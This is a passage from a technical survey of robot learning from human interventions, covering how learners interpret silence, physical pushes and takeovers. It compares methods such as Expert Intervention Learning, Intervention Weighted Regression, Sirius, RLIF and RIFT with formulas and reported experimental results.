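People also use silence in different ways. When people trained a learner with explicit feedback, Taylor, Littman and colleagues found that some used a lack of feedback to indicate whether an action was correct or incorrect. Learners that interpreted this silence accurately could learn significantly faster. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), a longer paper by the same group, criticises earlier methods for assuming that all trainers give feedback in the same way. When a teacher doesn't take over, the natural reading is that the learner is doing well enough to be left alone, but a teacher may also stay silent during mistakes so that the learner can work out how to recover from them.

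### The choice of how to intervene

When a person can give several kinds of feedback, the kind they choose is itself informative. Jeon and colleagues call this *meta-choice*. If someone turns a robot off when they could have nudged it onto a better path, the robot can infer that no nudge would have been good enough.

They model this as two choices in sequence. The person first picks a type of feedback, with a probability proportional to

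exp(β₀ × the expected reward of the trajectories they would produce with that type)

and then picks a particular act of that type, with its own noise parameter. So β₀ describes the person's judgement about how to intervene, and the second parameter describes how well they carry it out.

To test the idea, Jeon and colleagues simulated a person who could correct a robot or switch it off as it crossed a grid containing lava. In one layout, every correction led through the lava, so switching off was best. A learner that considered the unused corrections became more certain that lava was bad than one that considered only the switch-off. In another layout, a correction was best, and the first learner inferred from the unused off switch that reaching the goal was important. In both layouts, the learner that considered the unused options did better in new environments, and its advantage grew as β₀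 rose.

The advantage depends on people choosing the type of feedback sensibly. When the simulated person chose at random, a learner that assumed the choice was deliberate drew badly wrong conclusions. Jeon and colleagues, who did not test real people, advise ignoring meta-choice if people turn out to choose poorly.

Taking the wheel is not one of the feedback types Jeon and colleagues list, but it fits their two-stage model well. The overseer first decides whether to take over, and then decides how to steer. The passenger who can't drive has a high β₀ for the first decision and a low β for the second, so a learner should take the disapproval seriously and largely disregard the corrective actions. The first decision also depends on what the overseer expects to achieve. People who know they steer badly will leave small faults alone and take over only when the learner is doing worse than they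 would. Effort has a similar effect, and Jeon and colleagues note that their model could include it. An overseer may tolerate a minor wobble without approving of it, because grabbing the wheel is tiring.

### Learning from a push

The same reasoning has been used on real robots. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot arm that carries a coffee mug too high above a table, and an owner who pushes the arm down. A conventional robot yields to the push and then returns to its planned path, so the owner has to keep pushing. Bajcsy and colleagues argue that if the owner needs to push, the robot's objective was wrong, and the robot should change it for the rest of the task.

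Their robot scores a path ξ by its *features*, such as the mug's height or tilt. It adds up each feature along the path to get the totals Φ(ξ) and multiplies them by a set of weights θ, which it doesn't know and has to estimate. When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push. It then compares the two paths and updates its weights:

new θ = old θ + α × (Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path))

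α sets the size of the update. If the height total is 10 on the planned path and 7 on the bent path, and α is 0.1, the weight on height falls by 0.3. The robot then plans a new path that keeps the mug lower for the rest of the task. Because the robot has changed its objective as well as its path, a push away from one obstacle can also keep it further from the next.

This update treats a takeover as both a demonstration and a disapproval. The plus term favors the path the person pushed toward, as a demonstration would, and the minus term penalizes the path the robot was going to take. If nobody pushes, the two paths are identical, so the weights don't change and this robot learns nothing.

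Ten people tried the method on a robot arm, in tasks such as keeping a cup upright or away from a laptop. They pushed with less force and for less time than with a conventional robot, and the arm came closer to the desired motion. On a seven-point scale, their rating of how well the robot understood them rose from 1.7 to 5.1, but they did not find it more predictable. The researchers had shown everyone the desired motion beforehand and programmed the robot with the relevant features, so the study doesn't show that pushes would reveal preferences nobody had specified.

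Pushes are also imprecise. Someone who pushes a cup toward the table may tilt it by accident, and the robot then learns to tilt cups. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) tried updating only the feature that had changed most. In a study with twelve people, this led to fewer updates in the wrong direction. When both the height and the tilt were wrong at the start, the robot's final objective was also more accurate. When only the height was wrong, the one-feature version did better on tilt but worse on height, the one thing people were trying to fix. Both versions treat every push as separate evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) drops this assumption and interprets connected pushes together.

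### When the learner has the wrong options in mind

Sometimes the person cares about something the robot has no feature for. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that doesn't represent distance to the table. An ordinary learner would explain a downward push by whichever of its features fits least badly, and change its behaviour for the wrong reason. Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate β along with the weights. If no set of weights makes the push look sensible, the estimate of β falls, and the robot treats the push as something its features can't explain. This works less well for a robot with many features, because it can usually find a combination that happens to explain a single push.

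A robot can also be wrong about what the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because they noticed only its flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger pack beside it will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

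Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in grids containing lava. Most did little harm, and some helped. The worst occurred when the robot assumed that the person had good options they lacked, and overlooked poor ones they did have. The person might then pick the better of two bad paths, which was also the worst path the robot had considered. In one case the robot concluded that the person wanted a long route with a lot of lava, when they wanted the opposite. The average loss from this kind of error was 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the options the robot considered also included everything the person could do. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming a large set of options.

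That advice comes from tests with demonstrations, and it can mislead the robot when it learns from silence. Suppose the person by the rug has only a stop button, but the robot thinks they can also take over. After a silence, its belief that the rug matters should fall to 0.23, but it falls to 0.12. If the button is also broken, silence is no evidence and the belief should stay at 0.50, but the robot still lowers it to 0.12. Assuming a large set of options is normally fairly safe because a person with two real options picks the better one, so their choice is never the worst in the assumed set. Someone who cannot intervene can only leave the robot alone. If the rug matters, that is the worst of the three options the robot thinks they have, so each silence moves its belief further from the truth.

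## What do the steps before a takeover, and the steps left alone, teach?

Human-gated DAgger learns from three of the twelve steps in the corridor run and discards the other nine. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) introduced Expert Intervention Learning, an algorithm that uses all twelve. A longer paper, *Expert Intervention Learning*, followed in 2021.

The algorithm aims for behaviour that is acceptable, not necessarily optimal. Spencer and colleagues argue that a learner would have to ask the expert about every state to become optimal everywhere, but many overseers just want driving they don't need to interrupt. For that, the learner only has to find the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

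They assume that the overseer has in mind a *good-enough set*, G, of state-action pairs. The overseer leaves the learner alone while it stays in G, even if they would have acted differently, and takes over to steer it back as soon as it leaves. The permitted set in human-gated DAgger contains only states, whereas G also depends on the action. Half a metre from the wall, for example, driving straight on may be outside G while steering away is inside it.

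### Three constraints on a cost function

The learner gives every action in every state a cost, Q(s, a), and picks the action with the lowest. This cost is only a score and doesn't have to equal a sum of future costs, because the problem contains no rewards or costs to add up. The algorithm shapes Q with three constraints, where B is a fixed threshold:

Q(s, a) ≤ B for steps the overseer left alone

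Q(s, a) > B for the last few steps before a takeover

Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for each corrective action a and every other action a′ in that state

If the algorithm labels the last three steps before a takeover as bad, then in the corridor run steps 1 to 4 count as good, steps 5 to 7 count as bad, and steps 8 to 10 are demonstrations to copy. Steps 11 and 12 begin a new stretch that ends without a takeover, so they also count as good.

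A step can be labeled both as bad and as an example to copy. At step 8 the car is still very close to the wall, so a designer may want to mark the start of the recovery as bad but still have the learner copy it. The overseer's steering then has a cost above B, and every alternative has a higher cost. The learner should avoid that position, but if it gets there, it should steer as the overseer did.

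Counting broken constraints gives a function that is hard to minimise, so the algorithm uses *hinge losses*, which grow with the size of each violation:

good step: max(0, Q(s, a) − B)

bad step: max(0, B − Q(s, a))

corrective action: the sum over all a′ of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′))

Training minimises ℓ_B + λℓ_C, where ℓ_B is the loss on good and bad steps, ℓ_C is the loss on corrective actions, and λ sets the importance of copying. Spencer and colleagues use B = 0 and λ = 1. With these values, a score of 0.4 at step 3 adds 0.4 to the loss, and a score of −0.5 at step 6 adds 0.5. If at step 8 the overseer's hard left scores 0.2, straight on scores 0.1 and right scores 0.6, the step adds 0.1, because only straight on wrongly scores lower than the overseer's choice, by 0.1.

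All three losses are zero if Q equals B for every state and action, even though such a Q doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones. Ordinary hinge losses prevent this with a margin, which requires good and bad scores to differ by some minimum amount.

### What the guarantee covers

As in DAgger, training proceeds in rounds and uses the steps from all of them. Spencer and colleagues prove that after N rounds, at least one of the learner's policies has

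expected loss ≤ ε_N + γ_N

in the states that this policy itself reaches. Here ε_N is the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight, and γ_N is the average regret, meaning how much worse the learner did than that policy over the N rounds. The proof is short. The learner's average loss is ε_N plus its regret, and the best of its policies can't be worse than the average. For suitable losses, the regret shrinks roughly as 1/N.

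The guarantee requires the losses to be convex in the learner's parameters, which is true if Q is a weighted sum of features but generally not if Q is a neural network. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the labels are correct, so if the algorithm labels the wrong steps as bad, a learner with a low loss has learned those mistakes.

The same theorem applies to each part of the loss separately. With ℓ_B alone, a learner could train only on presses of an emergency stop button. Human-gated DAgger corresponds to ℓ_C alone, so its guarantee covers how well the learner copies recoveries but not how often it needs them.

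### Perfect recoveries and constant takeovers

Spencer and colleagues show the gap with an example with only two choices. If a car turns right at a junction, the overseer never has to intervene. If it turns left, it reaches a second junction, where the overseer always takes over and turns left. Each bad step or wrongly copied action adds a penalty of 1.

| Policy at first junction | Policy at second junction | Loss on good and bad steps, ℓ_B | Copying loss, ℓ_C | Takeovers |
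|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 2 | 0 | Every run |
| Left | Right | 2 | 1 | Every run |
| Right | Left | 0 | 0 | None |
| Right | Right | 0 | 0 | None |

The policy in the top row copies the overseer perfectly but still provokes a takeover every time. Its copying loss is zero, the same as for the two policies that never need help, so training on ℓ_C alone would not change it. With ℓ_B included, the learner has to turn right at the first junction. In the bottom row, the car would make the wrong turn at the second junction, but it never gets there.

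The example leaves out the full demonstrations that human-gated DAgger normally starts with, and even one of them would probably show the right turn. The problem is more serious in states that the demonstrations don't cover, where a learner that has drifted off course often is.

### A small car with a human overseer

Spencer and colleagues first tested the algorithm in simulation, where it needed fewer expert samples and fewer samples overall than human-gated DAgger, DAgger or cloning. The simulated overseer matched the algorithm's assumptions exactly, because its cost function had the same form as the learner's and it took over whenever an action's cost passed a fixed threshold.

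The more informative test used a real one-tenth-scale car and a human overseer. At each step the car chose from 64 short paths, which it scored on features such as sharpness of turning and distance to the nearest obstacle. It practised a tight right turn for 24 rounds of 70 steps, and the overseer tried to intervene consistently to prevent collisions and jerky steering.

| Driver | Expert samples before collision-free driving | Total samples before collision-free driving | Jerkiness after 24 rounds | Mean distance to obstacles |
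|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Not reached in 1,680 | Not reached in 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| Human-gated DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| Human | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

Human-gated DAgger learned to avoid collisions sooner, after about 8 rounds compared with 16, but it kept weaving from side to side. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to its data, which consisted largely of abrupt recoveries. Expert Intervention Learning's data also included the smooth stretches that the overseer left alone, and its final jerkiness was much closer to the human's. The cloned policy was the smoothest of all but never stopped crashing, so smoothness isn't enough by itself.

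In the published conference reviews of the 2020 paper by Spencer and colleagues, two reviewers questioned this comparison. One thought it might be unfair because human-gated DAgger had used half as many samples. But the sample counts stop at the first collision-free policy, while the jerkiness figures for both methods come from the end of 24 rounds. The other reviewer suggested that Expert Intervention Learning was slower because it was learning to avoid collisions and drive smoothly at the same time. The experiment can't settle this because it used only one corner and one overseer.

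### Over-eager, passive and inconsistent overseers

In simulation, Spencer and colleagues varied how readily the overseer took over. An over-eager overseer had to supply more samples because the learner rarely got far enough to make a mistake it could learn from. At the extreme, the overseer drives all the time and the method becomes behavioural cloning. A passive overseer rarely intervened, so the learner received little correction or disapproval. An intermediate threshold for intervening gave the best results.

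Spencer and colleagues studied the effect of an inconsistent overseer in a car-racing game where the learner saw only a coarse image of the track. The overseer, a trained neural network, often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike, so the algorithm labelled some bad steps as good and some good steps as bad. Expert Intervention Learning and human-gated DAgger both learned faster than DAgger at first, then stopped improving. The researchers expect a novice human overseer to have a similar effect.

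Even a skilled overseer can give the algorithm contradictory data. One of the 2020 reviewers described an expert who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. Both choices are fine, but a run that passes on the left requires left to have a lower cost than right, and a run that passes on the right requires the opposite.

### Earlier work on silence

Another reviewer liked the method but objected to the claim of novelty, because researchers in interactive machine learning had already studied implicit feedback extensively. The published paper cites some of the examples the reviewer named, but still describes the approach as new for continuous, real-time control shared between a person and a robot.

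One of these examples was the work on silence by Loftin and his collaborators. In 2014, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, modelled a trainer who can reward an action, punish it or do nothing. Let ε be the chance that the trainer misjudges an action, μ⁺ the chance of silence after an action they judge correct, and μ⁻ the chance of silence after one they judge wrong. Then

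P(silence | correct action) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence | wrong action) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

If a trainer mostly gives rewards, with ε = 0.1, μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9, silence follows a correct action 18 percent of the time and a wrong one 82 percent, so it is strong evidence of a mistake. If the trainer mostly punishes, with those values of μ⁺ and μ⁻ swapped, silence is equally strong evidence of approval. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, silence carries no information.

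Volunteers used rewards and punishments to train an animated dog to chase rats away from a cornfield. One algorithm, which ignored silence because it assumed that μ⁺ and μ⁻ were equal, learned the task perfectly in 23 percent of sessions. Another, which inferred each trainer's habits from their earlier feedback, learned it perfectly in 50 percent. Most of these volunteers had experience training dogs, which often involves giving treats for good behaviour and withholding them otherwise.

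Expert Intervention Learning always treats silence as approval, which would be right for a trainer who mostly punishes. Such trainers were rare in the studies by Loftin and colleagues, where the trainer mostly punished in 6 of 227 sessions and mostly gave rewards in 125. An overseer who can only take the steering wheel cannot reward the learner, so silence more naturally means approval. If the overseer could also praise the car, its designers would have to reconsider what silence means.

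*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), which the reviewer also cited, questions the common assumption that a person's feedback doesn't depend on the learner's current policy. People may accept clumsy driving from a beginner and object to it later. In that case the good-enough set shrinks during training, but Expert Intervention Learning keeps all its old labels, so a wobble that the overseer tolerated in round 1 still counts as good in round 20.

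### Weighted cloning

A simpler alternative to cost functions, which also uses the whole record, is to keep cloning actions but give some steps more weight than others.

*Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) presents an early method of this kind, Intervention Weighted Regression. Remote operators could take over a simulated robot arm by moving a smartphone. The arm has to pass through *bottlenecks*, where only a precise sequence of movements works, such as fitting a coffee pod into its holder. Operators tend to take over as the arm enters a bottleneck and hand back control once it is through, so their timing shows where the hard parts are.

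Mandlekar and colleagues keep the learner's own steps as well. A learner retrained only on corrections can change its behaviour a great deal from one round to the next and start making new mistakes. Copying some of its old behaviour keeps it near the places where it has corrections to draw on. Training samples steps in proportion to

α × (corrective steps) + (learner's steps)

where α is the number of learner's steps divided by the number of corrective steps. Each group then supplies half of every training batch. In the corridor run, α is 9/3 = 3, so each corrective step counts three times as much as each of the others.

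The method was tested on threading a rod through a ring, with one operator, and on loading a coffee machine, with three operators. All the methods that used takeovers received similar numbers of corrective steps.

| Method | Threading success | Coffee success |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| Human-gated DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| All steps, equal weight | 74.7% | Not tested |
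| Intervention Weighted Regression | 87.3% | 87.5% |

Keeping the learner's steps made little difference to the final threading score unless the corrective steps also got extra weight. The improvement doesn't seem to come from better data. When Mandlekar and colleagues trained their method on data collected with human-gated DAgger, it still reached 87.3 percent on threading and 85.6 percent on coffee. These figures somewhat overstate every method's performance, since they come from the best saved version of each policy.

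Welte and Rayyes write that human-gated DAgger teaches a learner to recover from errors but not to stay within the target area, and that Intervention Weighted Regression addresses this by storing all the data. But it doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones. In the corridor run, the learner would copy steps 5 to 7, which took it toward the wall, as closely as steps 1 to 4.

Sirius, a system from Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, leaves those steps out. It sorts the data into four classes: full demonstrations, corrective steps, the learner's ordinary steps, and the learner's steps just before a takeover. If P(c) is the share of class c in the data and P*(c) is the share the designers want, each step in that class gets the weight

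w = P*(c) / P(c)

and training maximises the sum of w × log π(a | s). Liu and colleagues set P* to one half for corrective steps and to zero for steps just before a takeover. Demonstrations keep their actual share, and the learner's ordinary steps make up the rest. Suppose the data is 20 percent demonstrations, 60 percent ordinary steps, 10 percent steps just before a takeover and 10 percent corrective steps. The weights are then 1, 0.5, 0 and 5.

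Here is how the three methods would treat the corridor run if both Sirius and Expert Intervention Learning blamed three steps:

| Steps | Expert Intervention Learning | Intervention Weighted Regression | Sirius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4, 11 and 12 | Keep the cost at or below B | Copy, weight 1 | Copy, weight 1 |
| 5 to 7 | Push the cost above B | Copy, weight 1 | Ignore, weight 0 |
| 8 to 10 | Rank the overseer's action best | Copy, weight 3 | Copy, weight 2 |

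Sirius stops the learner from copying steps 5 to 7, but doesn't teach it to avoid them. This is a weaker but safer use of the takeover. If step 5 was good driving, Sirius loses one example, whereas Expert Intervention Learning teaches the car to avoid that step.

After three rounds, Sirius had a higher success rate than Intervention Weighted Regression on all four of Liu and colleagues' tasks, two in simulation and two on a real arm. They report improvements of 8 percent in simulation and 27 percent on the real arm over the best earlier methods. In simulation, treating the steps before a takeover as ordinary ones or removing the extra weight on corrections made the results worse. Raising the share of corrections above one half also made them worse, perhaps because it left too little variety in the data. Only one person operated the robot in each task, so the results may partly reflect that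 person's habits.

Liu and colleagues also looked at which runs the robot could discard from its memory. On one task, it did at least as well keeping only 500 of more than 3,000 runs as it did keeping them all, provided that it discarded the runs with the fewest takeovers first. The steps that people left alone were useful in training, but most of them apparently repeated information from other steps.

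### How many earlier steps to blame

Both Sirius and Expert Intervention Learning treat the 15 steps before each takeover as bad, but for different reasons. Liu and colleagues measured their operator's reaction time at about two seconds, or roughly 15 robot actions. Spencer and colleagues chose 15 because their car planned that many steps ahead, so by the time of a takeover it had usually been heading for trouble for about that long. They considered the human's reaction time much shorter. Because a suitable number depends on the robot as well as the person, 15 may not suit another system.

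One of the 2020 reviewers asked what would happen if the number was wrong. Spencer and colleagues write that a poor choice makes the method gradually more like human-gated DAgger, which would limit the damage. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) report less reassuring results for overseers who take over late because they are distracted or hope the learner will recover by itself. In a highway simulator with human overseers, Expert Intervention Learning crashed or left the road in every test run and averaged 130 units of distance, while human-gated DAgger failed in 85 percent of runs and averaged 510.

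Zhu and colleagues tried blaming the last 5 steps before a takeover, and also the last 30. Blaming all 30 worked poorly because many of those steps were fine. Blaming only a few and labeling all the others good also worked poorly, because some of those others were mistakes the overseer had been slow to correct. They therefore labeled steps good only if they came more than 30 steps before a takeover, and used this version for the highway result. They think the learner still overvalued risky driving. But on a roundabout, the learner crashed less often than one trained with human-gated DAgger and completed the task about equally often, so late takeovers don't always ruin the method.

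Their own method asks the overseer to rate how late each takeover was, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a crash that was already unavoidable. It then compares 30-step stretches of driving instead of labelling single steps. If one stretch ended in a takeover and another did not, and the overseer was at least as tolerant during the first, then the first should have the higher total cost. The method learns a cost c(s, a) for each step by fitting

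P(stretch i costs more than stretch j) = exp(Cᵢ) / (exp(Cᵢ) + exp(Cⱼ))

where Cᵢ is the sum of c over stretch i. No one has to decide which step was to blame. If drifting toward a wall appears in many stretches that end in a takeover and few that don't, the cost of drifting rises. A second loss keeps these costs realistic by adding noise to the expert's actions and requiring the cost to match the size of the noise.

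On the highway, this learner failed in 34 percent of runs and covered 928 units. It had advantages over the other methods, including the overseer's ratings and extra runs that nobody supervised. Without the extra runs it still covered 833 units, and with much cruder ratings it covered 706. When Zhu and colleagues removed the second loss, the learner failed in 99 percent of runs, so comparing stretches was not enough by itself.

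Late takeovers also make the corrective actions less useful. An overseer who brakes just before a tree shows the learner how to avoid hitting trees, but not how to stay on the road. Zhu and colleagues used human-gated DAgger to train a controller for a simulated humanoid, with equal amounts of data for short, medium and long delays before takeover. Average reward fell from 4,165 with short delays to 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long ones.

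The start of a correction can also be unreliable, because people hesitate or move abruptly as they take control. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which describes training across 96 robots, therefore uses a chunk of actions only if a person supplied every action in it, which excludes any chunk that spans the switch from robot to human.

### Later comparisons

On robot arms, Intervention Weighted Regression did better than human-gated DAgger in one study, and Sirius did better than Intervention Weighted Regression in another, but Liu and colleagues did not test Sirius against human-gated DAgger. Expert Intervention Learning is harder to rank. Mandlekar and colleagues did not test it, and noted that it applied only to discrete actions and had been demonstrated only in driving. It did better than human-gated DAgger on smoothness when the overseer was consistent, but much worse on the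 highway when overseers intervened late.

Newer work often combines takeovers with reinforcement learning, which can make a learner less dependent on the quality of the corrections. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) compares a skilled operator with an unskilled one on a task of pushing a T-shaped block. After an hour of training, human-gated DAgger averaged 63 percent success, but its confidence interval extended down to 40 percent. The reinforcement-learning method depended less on who operated the robot, although the comparison rests on only one training run per operator. Newer studies still use Sirius for comparison, for example *GAINS* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning from inconsistent takeovers.

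## Can being interrupted serve as the only reward?

Expert Intervention Learning and Sirius treat takeovers as judgements, but they also copy what the overseer did. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) dropped the copying in *RLIF*. Their learner gets a reward of −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step, and looks for the policy that collects the most reward. Luo and colleagues reason that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well.

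The overseer's driving still goes into the data, with a reward of 0, because it shows where other actions lead. Using it requires an *off-policy* algorithm, which can learn from actions another driver chose. Luo and colleagues took an existing one, RLPD, and changed only its training data.

### How the blame spreads back

In the corridor run, only step 7 gets a −1. The earlier steps get their share of the blame through the value function:

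Q(s, a) = reward for this step + γ × value of the next state

The *discount* γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9, the car always drives the same way, and nothing after the takeover adds to the penalty. The values are then:

| Step | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | −1 | −0.9 | −0.81 | −0.73 | −0.53 |

Nobody has to decide in advance that the last 15 steps were bad. The blame can also shift to different steps as the learner improves. Suppose the car learns that a sharp left at step 6 prevents the takeover. Once it makes that turn every time, steps 1 to 5 no longer lead to a penalty, and their values rise to 0. Going straight at step 6 keeps its value of −0.9. If no steering at step 6 could have prevented the takeover, the blame stays on step 5. With enough practice, the blame settles on the actions that make a takeover unavoidable,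 whereas Expert Intervention Learning keeps its original labels.

Luo and colleagues checked this on a six-by-six grid, small enough to compute the values exactly. The learner found the right route to the goal from takeovers alone.

### A good judge who drives badly

What the learner can gain depends on when the overseer takes over. Luo and colleagues give their model overseer two policies, one to act with and one to judge by. Q_ref is the value function of the judging policy. The probability of a takeover is

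β, if Q_ref(s, overseer's action) > Q_ref(s, learner's action) + δ

1 − β, otherwise

where β is close to 1, such as 0.95, and δ is how much worse the learner's action has to be before the overseer reacts. Suppose δ is 2 and Q_ref is 10 for the overseer's hard left. If it is 4 for going straight on, the overseer takes over with probability 0.95. If it is 9, the probability is only 0.05.

Let V* be the expected total task reward of the best possible policy, V_ref that of the policy the overseer judges by, and V_exp that of the policy the overseer acts with. For a learner that collects as much intervention reward as possible, the theorem gives

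V* − V(learner) ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ)

Here ε is the larger of the learner's two rates of disagreement, one with the judging policy and one with the acting policy, in the states the learner visits. Applying the same analysis to DAgger replaces the minimum with V* − V_exp.

Suppose the best policy earns 100, the judging policy 95 and the acting policy 60. With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, the last term is 0.5 × 0.2/0.1 = 1. The learner's shortfall is then at most 6, compared with 41 for DAgger. DAgger trains the learner to drive as the overseer does. RLIF instead trains it to drive in a way the overseer would not interrupt, so even a passenger who can't drive could in principle train a good driver.

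The proof needs stronger assumptions than this example suggests. It uses a stricter takeover rule, under which the overseer also compares the learner's action with what the judging policy would do. Under the rule given above, the overseer compares it only with their own next action, so a clumsy overseer may let a bad steer pass because they would have steered no better. The theorem also assumes that the overseer's own driving would never trigger a takeover. Under the stricter rule, this can be true only if the overseer drives almost as well as they judge. With the numbers above, this assumption limits the gap between V_ref and V_exp to δ/(1 − γ) = 5, but the gap in the example is 35.

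So the theorem doesn't strictly cover a very clumsy overseer, but its main idea still applies. If the overseer holds every step to the standard of the judging policy, a learner that never provokes a takeover can fall short of that policy by at most δε/(1 − γ), however badly the overseer drives.

### Simulated hands and legs

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on a simulated robot hand that turns a pen, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. Trained neural networks of varying skill served as overseers. On the pen task, when the overseer itself succeeded only about 10 percent of the time, RLIF's learner succeeded in 64 percent of attempts, compared with 29 percent for human-gated DAgger and 9 percent for DAgger.

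The table gives averages over three levels of overseer skill. Pen scores are success rates, and on the other two tasks a score of 100 matches a near-optimal reference policy.

| Method | When the overseer took over | Pen | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLIF | When the learner's action had a much lower value | 78 | 104 | 109 |
| RLIF | At random | 35 | 67 | 91 |
| Human-gated DAgger | When the two actions differed by a set amount | 54 | 37 | 49 |
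| Human-gated DAgger | At random | 38 | 67 | 51 |
| Behavioural cloning | Never | 54 | 44 | 65 |

The timing of takeovers matters, since random takeovers cut RLIF's pen score by more than half and left it below cloning. But timing doesn't explain the whole gain, because RLIF with random takeovers still beat standard human-gated DAgger on the walker and the hopper. When human-gated DAgger also got random takeovers, RLIF's advantage disappeared on the walker, where RLIF's scores varied widely between runs, but remained large on the hopper.

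One likely reason is that even a random takeover penalises a step the learner chose, while the overseer's steps get 0. The learner also started with 10 to 50 recorded runs by a skilled policy, all with a reward of 0. It therefore still gets more reward by acting like the skilled policy, even if takeovers happen at random. Luo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They tested what happens when the overseer's judgement gets worse. On the walker, an overseer who acted at the 20 percent level but judged with a near-optimal value function trained a learner that scored 103. When the same overseer judged with a value function from a 10 percent policy, the learner scored 34. An overseer who acted well but judged with that poor value function trained learners that averaged 79, though scores varied very widely between runs.

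These comparisons favour RLIF somewhat. Its simulated overseers judged with value functions, which contain information about the task's real reward, whereas the overseers for human-gated DAgger only checked how far two actions differed. Xue, An and Yan (2025), in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, attribute RLIF's ability to surpass its overseers to this extra information. In their tests on the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, RLIF scored between 12 and 21 on a scale where 100 is expert level, which they blame on inaccurate value functions.

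### A peg and a piece of cloth

Human overseers don't compute value functions, so Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real robot arm. The operator took control by touching a 3D mouse and gave it back by letting go. In one task, the arm had to fit a peg into a hole with a 1.5-millimetre tolerance. In the other, it had to hook a piece of cloth and pull it open, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand.

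Training started from five imperfect demonstrations. After six rounds, or about 20 minutes, the arm succeeded in all 20 test attempts with the peg. After seven rounds, it succeeded in 19 of 20 with the cloth. Each attempt lasted at most five seconds, so the learner never had to link a takeover to an action more than five seconds earlier. The result may not carry over to other people and tasks. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had four participants supervise simulated robots, and RLIF failed to learn within the time allowed.

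### The car that stays where it is

A learner can get a total of at most zero from the intervention reward, and every policy that never provokes a takeover gets zero. If the overseer in the corridor reacts only to danger, a car that drives safely to the far end scores zero, but so does a car that stays at the start or one that crashes while nobody is watching.

The discount can even make it worthwhile to be slow. Discounted to the start of the run, the penalty for a takeover after step 7 is 0.53. A car that drifts toward the wall at half the speed is taken over after step 14, which reduces the penalty to 0.25.

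Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, work out how far a takeover signal narrows the choice of policy. If the overseer interrupts every action that differs from the best policy's, only the best policy avoids takeovers. If the overseer objects to only one action in one state, a huge number of policies avoid them, and many of these are useless. RLIF's algorithm also includes a bonus for varied actions, so among the policies that avoid takeovers it favours behaviour that is as random as the overseer will tolerate. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning maximises reward plus this bonus. Pronovost and colleagues prove that as the weight on the bonus shrinks toward zero, RLIF amounts to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with a reward of zero everywhere, restricted to behaviour that provokes no takeovers.

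In one experiment with a simulated lunar lander, an automatic overseer stopped the craft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. The RLIF learner avoided these stops by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

Late takeovers weaken the signal further. With an overseer that compared values, as in the original RLIF tests, the learner landed successfully 62 percent of the time when takeovers were immediate, 46 percent when they came four steps late, and 1 percent when they came 32 steps late. This test was harder than the original because the overseer could only press an emergency stop, which ended the run and left the learner no corrective actions to learn from.

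Standing still was a poor strategy in the original simulations because the overseer compared every action with its own, and an idle walker's actions didn't match. Some people may judge similarly. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that participants tended to step in when a robot stopped making progress, so they would probably have interrupted an idle one. But a safety driver whose only job is to prevent crashes has no reason to interrupt a car for standing still.

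### Adding information about the task

The missing information can come from an earlier policy. Pronovost and colleagues propose a method called RIFT, which starts from a policy π₀, usually a cloned one, and gives each step the reward

−1 if it triggers a takeover (otherwise 0) + ω log π₀(a | s)

along with the bonus for varied actions. The second term penalises actions that π₀ would rarely choose. With ω at 0.001, it has little weight against a takeover, but it can decide between policies that all avoid takeovers. A cloned lander that lands badly still heads for the ground, so RIFT looks for a way to land that the overseer accepts. It succeeded about 99 percent of the time at every delay they tried.

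RIFT depends on π₀ containing some knowledge of the task. When Pronovost and colleagues used a π₀ that had learned only from takeovers, the success rate stayed near 50 percent. They also prove that no fixed rule for choosing among the tied policies can be right for every task.

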